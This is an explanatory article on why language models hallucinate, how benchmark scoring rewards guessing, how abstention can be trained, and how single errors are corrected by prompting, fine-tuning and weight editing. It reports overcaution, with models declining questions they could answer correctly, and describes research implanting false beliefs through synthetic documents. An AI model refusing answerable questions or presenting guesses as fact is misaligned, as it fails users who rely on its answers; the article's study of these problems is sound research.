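A newer and more capable model can hallucinate more because it answers more questions. In OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3, a reasoning model that followed o1, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for o1. Its accuracy was also higher, at 59% compared with 47%. Willison (2025) noted on his blog that OpenAI had shared few details of the test.

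If accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, o1 answered 63% of the PersonQA questions and o3 answered 92%. The SimpleQA results support this reading, because o3's two rates there add up to 100%. The 29-point increase on PersonQA consists of 12 points of accuracy and 17 points of hallucination, which suggests that most of o3's extra answers were wrong.

OpenAI gave a similar explanation: o3 makes more claims, so it gets more right and more wrong. But OpenAI added that it needed more research to understand the cause. The smaller o4-mini did worse, with a hallucination rate of 48% and an accuracy of 36%, which OpenAI attributed to its more limited world knowledge. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o1 or o3, so their results are evidence about training and behavior rather than scaling.

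Outside researchers suggested other causes, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Sources*, a summary of a New York Times report from May 2025. One was that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming makes models lose some ability in other areas. Another was that a model can make an error at each step of its reasoning and these errors build up. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models". None of these explanations came with an experiment that isolated the cause.

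Later reasoning models did better. In OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT requests with web access, GPT-5's thinking version had a much lower share of incorrect claims than o3. But on Li's questions about obscure facts, which models had to answer without web search, o3 scored 76.9% and GPT-5's thinking version 76.5%. Better recall of rare facts is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

A more cautious model can also look less knowledgeable than it is. On the same questions, Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. Li attributes the decline mainly to more frequent refusals, which lower the score because "I don't know" earns no credit.

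## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Li's test gave no credit for "I don't know", and most popular benchmarks do the same. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a large part of why hallucinations persist after post-training, because developers have less reason to train a model to abstain if abstaining lowers the model's published scores.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

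OpenAI gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about ten points and make about 3,640 false statements. A model that always abstains would rank lower because it would score zero, even though it would make no false statements.

Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the model might have about which answer is correct. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice.

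Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score from guessing is:

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), so a model that wants the highest score should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The table shows what happens to an answer that is 60% likely to be right:

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for a 60% chance |
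|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. On a question with four options, deducting a third of a point for a wrong answer makes a blind guess worth zero on average. The net score in AA-Omniscience deducts a full point for each wrong answer (L = 1).

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. With L = 3, a right answer would earn one point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because the rule is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it makes sense for a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In a talk on the same work, Vempala uses the term "behavioral calibration" to describe abstaining whenever confidence is below the target,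 whatever target is set.

### Which tests reward guessing

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. Those nine included GPQA, a multiple-choice test with no "I don't know" option, and SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty repair.

The tenth benchmark, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real chat requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

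Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrong, each time with a stated confidence of 0%, would have no calibration error.

OpenAI accepts that benchmarks do not directly cause hallucinations, but they may encourage them indirectly, because developers use scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which version to release. If two versions have the same knowledge, the one that guesses more will tend to score higher and be chosen. Developers also advertise accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) presented a rise in accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, as an improvement in factuality. More knowledge could produce such a rise,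 but so could more guessing, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Some prominent scoring methods have changed since the survey. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's rise on the firm's main combined index partly to fewer hallucinations. The current version of the firm's legal-work test, built with the company Harvey, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. Developers who want to top these rankings now have a reason to reduce false statements, which the nine benchmarks in the survey did not give them.

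### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and its successor GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions as written, then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
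| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 points. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is also more accurate, so its lower accuracy without the instruction came from answering fewer questions rather than from having less knowledge.

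The same figures give a rough measure of how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. The instruction led it to answer about 62 percentage points more of the questions, but only 6 of those points were right answers. Assuming the instruction did not change how well it did on questions it was already answering, about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. So without the instruction, GPT-5-mini mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. But fewer than half of the answers it did give were right, so it still answered too often for a test that deducts one point for a wrong answer.

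### Putting the marking scheme in the question

Developers may not adopt a method that reduces hallucinations if it also lowers accuracy. Kalai and colleagues tested this with a simple safeguard on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it responds "I don't know".

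*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes how a model that lacks the relevant knowledge often gives incompatible answers to the same question. The safeguard relies on this. If a model picked birthdays evenly at random, its two answers to a question would agree only about once in 365 questions.

On the plain SimpleQA questions, the safeguard had these effects. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the accuracies and net scores in the paper:

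| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the safeguard, all four models made far fewer errors but also lost accuracy. GPT-5's rate of wrong answers fell by 30 percentage points, and its rate of right answers fell by 7. The safeguard is worth using once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the model, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would give all four models lower scores for using it.

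The researchers then included the marking scheme in each question, an approach they call an open rubric. With a one-point penalty for errors, this alone raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the safeguard raised the scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26. The safeguard also helped when the stated penalty was zero, raising Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 73% and GPT-5's from 50% to 51%.

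The researchers had to change the safeguard for the test with no penalty, because abstaining has no benefit there. The model instead picked the better of its two answers, and having a second attempt produced the small gain in accuracy. Even so, a developer could add the double-checking and report better scores at every penalty level, where the usual marking would have shown a loss.

With one exception, the models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though its instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be correct.

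### Whether a model can tell what it does not know

A penalty can help only if something inside the model distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't. Its next-token probabilities are an obvious candidate. When asked for the capital of France, a model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Berlin". *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) objects that these probabilities reflect which words usually follow a question, not a check that Paris is the capital. A model could give a popular myth an equally high probability.

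The objection is right about what the number means, but the number can still be useful, because for many questions the usual continuation is also the true one. The GPT-5-mini results and the confidence signals that Yona and colleagues describe both suggest that models contain some usable information about when their answers are likely to be wrong.

OpenAI argues that recognizing its limits can be easier for a model than answering correctly. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. On AA-Omniscience, accuracy correlates strongly with model size but the hallucination rate does not, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Some small Nvidia models had better net scores than much larger competitors.

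In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found part of a mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions. They traced the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. Some features make the model more likely to say that it can't answer, and these are active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress these default features.

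When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it recognises the name, its default refusal switches off, and it answers basketball. When it is asked about "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers made up, the refusal stays on. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer during the Batkin question, the model answered that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

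The mechanism also suggests how a hallucination can happen without a deliberate guess. The model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but when asked for one of his papers it named a famous paper by other people. Plausibly, the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the specific fact. Li's results on places and organisations fit this explanation, since models often recognised the name of a famous institution but could not correctly give the year it opened. But Lindsey and colleagues traced a handful of examples in one model, which is not enough to tell how many hallucinations arise this way.

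### Training models to abstain

Developers can build the penalty for wrong answers directly into reinforcement learning. If training rewards only right answers, it reinforces lucky guesses but never abstentions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a reward that distinguishes right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% across four tests compared with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

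Another method asks the model to give an answer along with its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer (c = 0) gets −1 if the model states full confidence (q = 1) and 0 if it states none (q = 0). If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right as its confidence. Damani and colleagues found that training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not in the training data, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

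Both papers used open models much smaller than frontier models. For the strongest models, the best evidence is how the finished products behave.

### The Gemini 4 models

Google's models used to be among the worst at abstaining. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a 91% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Flash on AA-Omniscience, and Search Engine World's *Gemini 3.5 Flash fast answers are not the same as honest answers* reports 61% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 15% for Gemini 4 Argon and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

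Artificial Analysis also published Argon's accuracy on that version of the test, so it is possible to work out what it did with all the questions:

| Out of 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | about 7 or 8 | about 19 |
| Partial or abstained | about 42 or 43 | about 18 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 42 | 43 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | about 28 | about 6 |

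The two models score almost the same when the penalty for an error is one point, and Argon scores far higher when it is three. With a penalty of nine points, both would score below zero, because even Argon got only about 87% of its answers right. These comparisons assume that the models would behave the same way whatever the penalty, which may not be true.

Argon was also 5 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model, despite scoring 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis's main index. The most likely reason is that Argon declines to answer some questions it would have got right. If that explains the whole difference, guessing on the 42 or 43 questions it left unanswered would have added 5 right answers and more than 35 wrong ones.

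Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both have rates of about 4% on the current version of the test. Its questions differ from those in the earlier version, so Argon's fall from 15% is not evidence that the model itself improved. At a 4% rate, more than 90% of Argon's definite answers would be right if its accuracy is above about 30%, and it would earn a positive score even with a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer.

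This is good evidence that a leading model can abstain on most of the questions it can't answer and still answer many others. It also counts against the claim that developers have to correct errors one at a time, because Google can't have listed the questions in a largely private test. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the results, since Artificial Analysis found a mean difference of only 0.2 points between 86 models' scores on its public and private questions. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model's general release in October, so Argon is not only a research model.

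How Google achieved this is much less clear. The test records only a model's replies, and the same replies could result from penalties for errors, training on examples of abstention, or having the model check its answers while it reasons.

Google researchers have proposed "faithful uncertainty", the graded hedging that Yona and colleagues describe, but it can't explain Argon's rate alone. On AA-Omniscience, a model would get little or no credit for hedging a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

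### What too much caution costs

Declining a question has a downside if the model would have answered it correctly. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions that tested its own knowledge in a Google benchmark, while GPT-5 declined 13%. GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, which indicates how far a reader can trust the answers it gives. It was right on only 55.7% of all questions, which is how often a reader would get a correct answer.

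The open-rubric experiment suggests how often a cautious model abstains when it could have answered correctly. On plain questions, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 37% of the time and abstained on about a third. When told that errors carried no penalty, its accuracy rose to 46%. So roughly a quarter or more of its abstentions were on questions it could have got right, compared with about 9% for GPT-5-mini.

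Companies that buy these models often prefer an answer to an admission that the model does not know. The Executive Brief's *Google paper tackles LLM hallucinations with "faithful uncertainty"* says they usually optimise for coverage, the share of requests that get an answer, and so let models hallucinate. Labelled guesses might meet some of this demand without presenting errors as fact.

Outside a test, users hardly ever say how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary questions have an advantage here over open rubrics, which state the penalty for errors. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any penalty above zero would fit that ranking. The model has to infer the stakes from the request. An invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous, for example, while an invented acronym does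 little harm. Kalai and colleagues suggest tests that leave the penalty unstated and mark each error according to its context, though they concede that harm is difficult to judge. GPT-5's net score on plain questions was only 0.05, which shows how much a model can lose when it isn't told that errors count.

### Where the incentive does not reach

A model might learn to abstain on one kind of question and keep guessing on others. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. Damani and colleagues had better results with newer methods. AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics, so Argon's caution is not limited to one subject, but all the questions are short and have one correct answer. Caution on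 such questions does not guarantee that a model will leave a doubtful detail out of a long report, where it has to notice the gap without being asked.

Incentives can't explain every hallucination. A pretrained model produces false birthdays before any benchmark has scored it, and the familiar-name mechanism in Claude can fail even in a model trained to refuse. Better scoring can reduce errors that come with a usable sign of doubt, but many errors don't seem to have one.

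The safeguard that compares two answers gives a rough idea of how common these confident errors are. After it removed inconsistent answers, GPT-5 was still wrong on 14% of SimpleQA questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 20%. These errors made up a quarter of GPT-5's remaining answers and more than a third of Claude's. Some of the pairs may have agreed by chance, or the model may have misjudged two different answers as consistent. In the other cases, it made the same mistake twice. If its internal confidence in such an answer is 95%, even a nine-point penalty for errors gives it no reason to abstain, because the threshold for answering is only 90%.

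## What happens when one error is corrected inside a model

When a model confidently gives a false answer, someone has to supply the right one. Developers can try to fix a single known error by changing the model's instructions, the software around it, its training data, or, directly, its weights, which are the parameters by which the model multiplies its inputs.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, give the example of a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. Jakub Pachocki took over the post in May 2024, so the answer is out of date. Several other answers have to change with it, while some similar ones must stay the same:

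| Question | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is OpenAI's chief scientist? | Ilya Sutskever | Jakub Pachocki |
| Is Sutskever OpenAI's chief scientist? | Yes | No |
| Is Sutskever a former chief scientist of OpenAI? | No | Yes |
| Which company has Pachocki as its chief scientist? | None, or a guess | OpenAI |
| Where was OpenAI's chief scientist born? | Russia | Poland |
| Who was OpenAI's chief scientist in 2022? | Ilya Sutskever | Ilya Sutskever |
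| Where was Sutskever born? | Russia | Russia |
| Who is OpenAI's chief executive? | Sam Altman | Sam Altman |

Ideally, a developer would correct one wrong answer and the model's related answers would change to match. How well this works depends a lot on where the developer puts the correction.

### A line in the instructions

Companies usually put a block of text, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. Willison notes that the prompt for Claude 4.6 included a line stating that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without that line, the model would deny that he was president, because its training data ended too early and included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

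A line like this changes what the model reads but not its weights. It takes a minute to write, but the model has to process it in every conversation, including those unrelated to the president. That hardly matters for one correction, but 100,000 corrections of 20 tokens each would add two million tokens to every conversation. The line also works only where the developer puts it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's prompt updates apply to its website and apps but not to its API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their products.

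Rewordings are less of a problem when the correction is in the prompt, because the model reads it together with the question. Huang and colleagues tried seven ways of correcting hallucinations in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then asked about the same facts in other forms, such as yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. Putting the fact in the prompt was the only method that clearly improved these answers. However, models corrected this way were more likely than with other methods to abandon the corrected answer when a follow-up message said it was wrong.

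### A filter outside the model

A developer can also have ordinary software compare each question or answer with a list, and return a stored reply or block the answer when it finds a match. Each entry is easy to add and can't damage the model, but someone has to decide what counts as a match. A rule written to match "Who is OpenAI's chief scientist?" misses "Who holds the post of chief scientist at OpenAI?" A rule that blocks any answer containing both "Sutskever" and "chief scientist" also blocks the correct answer that Sutskever held the post in 2022.

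GRACE, a research method, has a similar problem even though it works within the model. It keeps corrections in a separate table and applies one when the model's internal state is close enough to a stored entry. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GRACE was generally the best method on the original question, but it made answers to other forms of the question worse than before. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting task instructions in front of the question lowered GRACE's score on Llama 3 8B from 99.8% to 41.2%.

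### Adding training examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. A developer could fine-tune the model on the question about the chief scientist, with "Jakub Pachocki" as the answer, until the model gives that answer. This can change any of the model's weights, including those it uses to recall other facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the side effects on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it got more of the separate test questions wrong. A simple formula fits the results well:

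accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is a percentage. K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half of the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.5%, and learning the unknown half as well would lower its score to about 36.4%.

The damage was worst when Gekhman and colleagues trained on nothing but unknown facts. If they stopped early, the model still correctly answered 96% of test questions about the kind of fact it had answered most reliably before this training. After 50 passes over the training data, it answered only 56% correctly. They recommend stopping early, which works well if the aim is to teach a style of answering. It is much less useful for correcting errors, because at that point the model has not learned most of the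 new facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect in open models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. The researchers then used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. With this penalty, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many of the new facts.

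To find out why a model loses old facts when it learns new ones, researchers taught a model which countries some invented places were in. Some names were made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about the realistic names lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by 39 points, while learning a million facts about the random codes lowered it by at most 4 points. The number of new facts therefore matters much less when their subjects do not resemble anything the model knows. Most corrections, however, concern real people, places and companies, whose names do resemble others.

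*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a finding that, after fine-tuning, newly learned answers become much more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

These experiments all used large sets of new facts. One extra example would do far less harm, but it might teach the model only one wording. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested what it takes to make a model use a new fact more widely. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 varied documents consistent with it, such as news articles and textbook pages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One fact was the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

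Models trained on the documents generally used the new facts in such tasks, and held to all but the least plausible ones when a second model argued against them. When the fact was only in the prompt, models used it but often abandoned it under argument. Models edited with AlphaEdit, which changes a few weights directly, did badly both at using the facts and at holding to them. Slocum and colleagues were implanting falsehoods, and a true correction might need fewer documents because less of the model's other knowledge would contradict it. Still, 40,000 documents is a lot for one fact, even if a program writes them.

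### How model editing changes a fact

Model editing means changing a few of a model's weights to replace one stored fact. Most current methods are based on ROME and MEMIT, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 and 2023. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the shared approach "locate-then-edit".

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model on a sentence that it completed correctly. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, so that it no longer gave the correct answer, and then restored the original hidden states one at a time. The states that brought the answer back were the ones that mattered most for recalling the fact. They were often at the last token of the subject, which in the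 chief scientist example would be the end of "OpenAI".

The next step is to compute the change. At the chosen layer, a table of weights W turns the hidden state k for "OpenAI" into an output Wk, which leads the model to say "Sutskever". The method searches for a different output, m, that would lead it to say "Pachocki". It then needs a change Δ to the weights such that (W + Δ)k = m. If nothing else mattered, the smallest such change would be:

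Δ = (m − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

This also changes the output for any other hidden state k′, by:

Δk′ = (m − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

If k′ has nothing in common with k, k · k′ is zero and the output for k′ stays the same. If the ratio at the end is 0.7, the output for k′ shifts 70% as much as the output for "OpenAI". Kaplan and colleagues derive a similar expression for fine-tuning, which explains why realistic names did more damage than random codes. ROME and MEMIT limit changes to other outputs by trying to preserve those for a sample of ordinary text, but similar hidden states still overlap.

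ROME edits one fact by changing one layer, while MEMIT edits many facts at once by changing several layers. Both methods require access to the model's weights, so a company with only API access can't use them. They take far less computation than retraining the whole model.

### The three tests of an edit

*HoReN* (2026), a paper on making many edits in succession, formally defines the usual tests for an edit. Reliability means that the edited model gives the new answer to the original question. Generalisation means that it also gives the new answer to a rewording, such as "Who serves as chief scientist at OpenAI?" Locality means that it answers unrelated questions as it did before. After a thousand edits, the model must pass all three tests for every edit.

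Published editing methods typically score about 96% on reliability, the share of errors they correct. Yang and colleagues tested six methods on ordinary questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, and the average score was 38.5%. ROME corrected 58.5% of the errors and MEMIT 55.2%. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so damage from earlier edits did not cause the low scores.

Most of the gap came from how researchers had been testing edits. The usual test software feeds the model the correct tokens of the answer as it generates, so one mistake can't lead to another. It also cuts the reply off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues let the model finish its reply on its own. Asked about April Fools' Day, one edited model gave the expected answer, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly and then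 kept repeating his name. The second reply is repetitive rather than false, so 38.5% probably understates how often the replies contained the new fact.

Older tests were also too easy because they included questions the model could already answer. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B answered 37–61% of questions correctly on three popular tests before any editing. A fine-tuning method called FT-M had near-perfect scores on the older tests, but it corrected only about 60% of the hallucinations they had verified in two of the three models.

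Even a successful edit may do little more than attach the new answer to a name. In one example from Liu, Xu and colleagues, an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model then has to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On three of four datasets, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer (in this example, "English") 52–89% of the time, depending on the method. However, "not English" was true before the edit, which makes the result less damning.

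Their reverse experiment is more convincing. They edited the model with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", then asked what her mother tongue was. On the same three datasets, the model gave the ruled-out answer 67–92% of the time. The rate was lower on the fourth dataset, at 34–56%, but ordinary edits also succeeded less often there.

### Answers that should follow from an edit

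If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, the league he plays in and the country he lives in change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model edited to change one fact also gave correct answers about such consequences, and about related facts that should stay the same. They counted only edits that had worked, and only related questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, the editing methods averaged 38–66% accuracy.

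After edits with ROME, GPT-2 got about 27% of the logical consequences right and kept only 38% of the other facts about the same subject that should not have changed. The second result makes sense given how ROME works, because different questions about a subject produce similar hidden states at its last token. In the example, editing the model's answer about OpenAI's chief scientist could easily disturb its answer about the chief executive.

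Well-known subjects may be the hardest to edit consistently, because so many other facts depend on them. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the editing method ROME got the logical consequences of an edit right 54% of the time for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% of the time for popular ones. Putting the new fact in the prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points on average on one model and by 29 on another.

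These are old models, and ROME did better on the larger ones. In *MQuAKE* (2023), GPT-J recalled real-world changes almost perfectly after most kinds of edit, but did much worse on questions that combined several facts, like the one about the chief scientist's birthplace. Having it reason step by step helped substantially, and many current models do this before they answer. But in the newer tests by Huang and colleagues, most editing methods still left answers to such questions no better than before the edit, and often worse.

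### What many edits do to a model

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT then gave the right answer to at most 0.2% of the corrected questions. FT-M did best, with about 40%, but models edited with it scored between 0.4% and 20% on unrelated questions.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation for why repeated edits degrade a model's general abilities. Each table of weights responds most strongly to a few patterns in its input. The model's general abilities depend heavily on these patterns, which repeated edits gradually distort.

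MEMIT's results vary a lot between studies. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in a test on GPT-J, ROME had lost all its earlier corrections by the 25th edit, while MEMIT kept all of its own. But *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), by Thede, Roth and colleagues, found that MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. That paper introduced WikiBigEdit, a set of more than 500,000 questions based on real changes to the database Wikidata. The number of edits MEMIT makes at a time may explain part of the difference, since Yang and colleagues found that it works best when it makes them all at once.

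The effect of editing also depends on the model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits in batches of 100. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a Qwen model's score fell only from 63% to 61%, but a Mistral model ended at 24%, about chance. Throughout these runs, edit success stayed at 100% and locality scores looked normal.

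Anand also found damage that MMLU does not detect. After 1,000 edits by a gentle form of fine-tuning, the Qwen model had the same MMLU score as before but was worse at judging which documents to trust. Anand asked it about unedited facts, giving it a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one with each question. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 47% with fine-tuning and to 45% with MEMIT. Few real searches return such a difficult mixture, but chatbots often have to choose between their own memory and a document.

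### Newer editors and external memories

Some editing methods avoid collapse. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Edits, More Stable* that the methods that remain stable over long runs all rescale each update using running statistics from earlier ones. This step prevents an immediate collapse in performance and can even allow early edits to make later ones more likely to succeed. REVIVE, proposed in *Spectral Characterization*, removes the parts of each update that would distort the strongest patterns. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In its case study, Llama 3 8B gave correct answers for both early and recent edits after 20,000 edits.

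These results justify some optimism about how many edits a model can take. But AlphaEdit was also meant to protect unrelated knowledge, and 1,000 edits with it still reduced Anand's Qwen model to roughly chance accuracy on MMLU. A new editor therefore needs to pass tests of general ability and follow-on facts as well as the usual three tests.

External memories avoid most of the damage by leaving the original weights alone, but the system still has to detect when a correction applies. In tests by Thede and colleagues, models edited with WISE, which stores edits in separate copies of some weights, fell back to their unedited accuracy within 10,000 updates. Storing the corrected questions and answers and retrieving the two closest matches worked much better. With this method, models answered about 79% of reworded questions correctly over the full set of updates, but took up to twice as long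 as usual to answer.

The same memory barely helped with questions that combined two changed facts, because the software found both facts only 10% of the time. Even when it did, the models rarely combined them. So a stored note that Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist may not correct the answer about where OpenAI's chief scientist was born. The models in that study had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably combine the facts better, but they would still depend on the software to find them.

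## Whether the list of errors can be worked through

The methods described so far do not reliably correct false answers without disturbing the rest of the model. Even if they did, developers would still have to find the errors, and many are so rare that they may not appear for years.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that fixing problems as they come up can't work when most of the value or risk lies in rare cases. Its first example is a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month and pays out about $5 million once a year, $25 million once a decade, and in general about N million dollars every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent that kind of fire, and eventually eliminates 95% of fires. According to the essay, the insurer will still go broke, because its average loss is infinite and comes from disasters that haven't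 happened yet.

These figures don't imply an infinite average loss. Paying $5 million once a year averages about $0.4 million a month, $25 million once a decade averages about $0.2 million, and larger claims add less and less. The average would be infinite if large claims were common enough for each size to add $1 million a month, such as $25 million every 25 months, $125 million every 125 months, and so on without limit. A commenter pointed out that an insurer can't lose more than the total it has insured. The essay's writer agreed that losses usually have a limit, but said the real difficulty is the large number of unrelated rare events.

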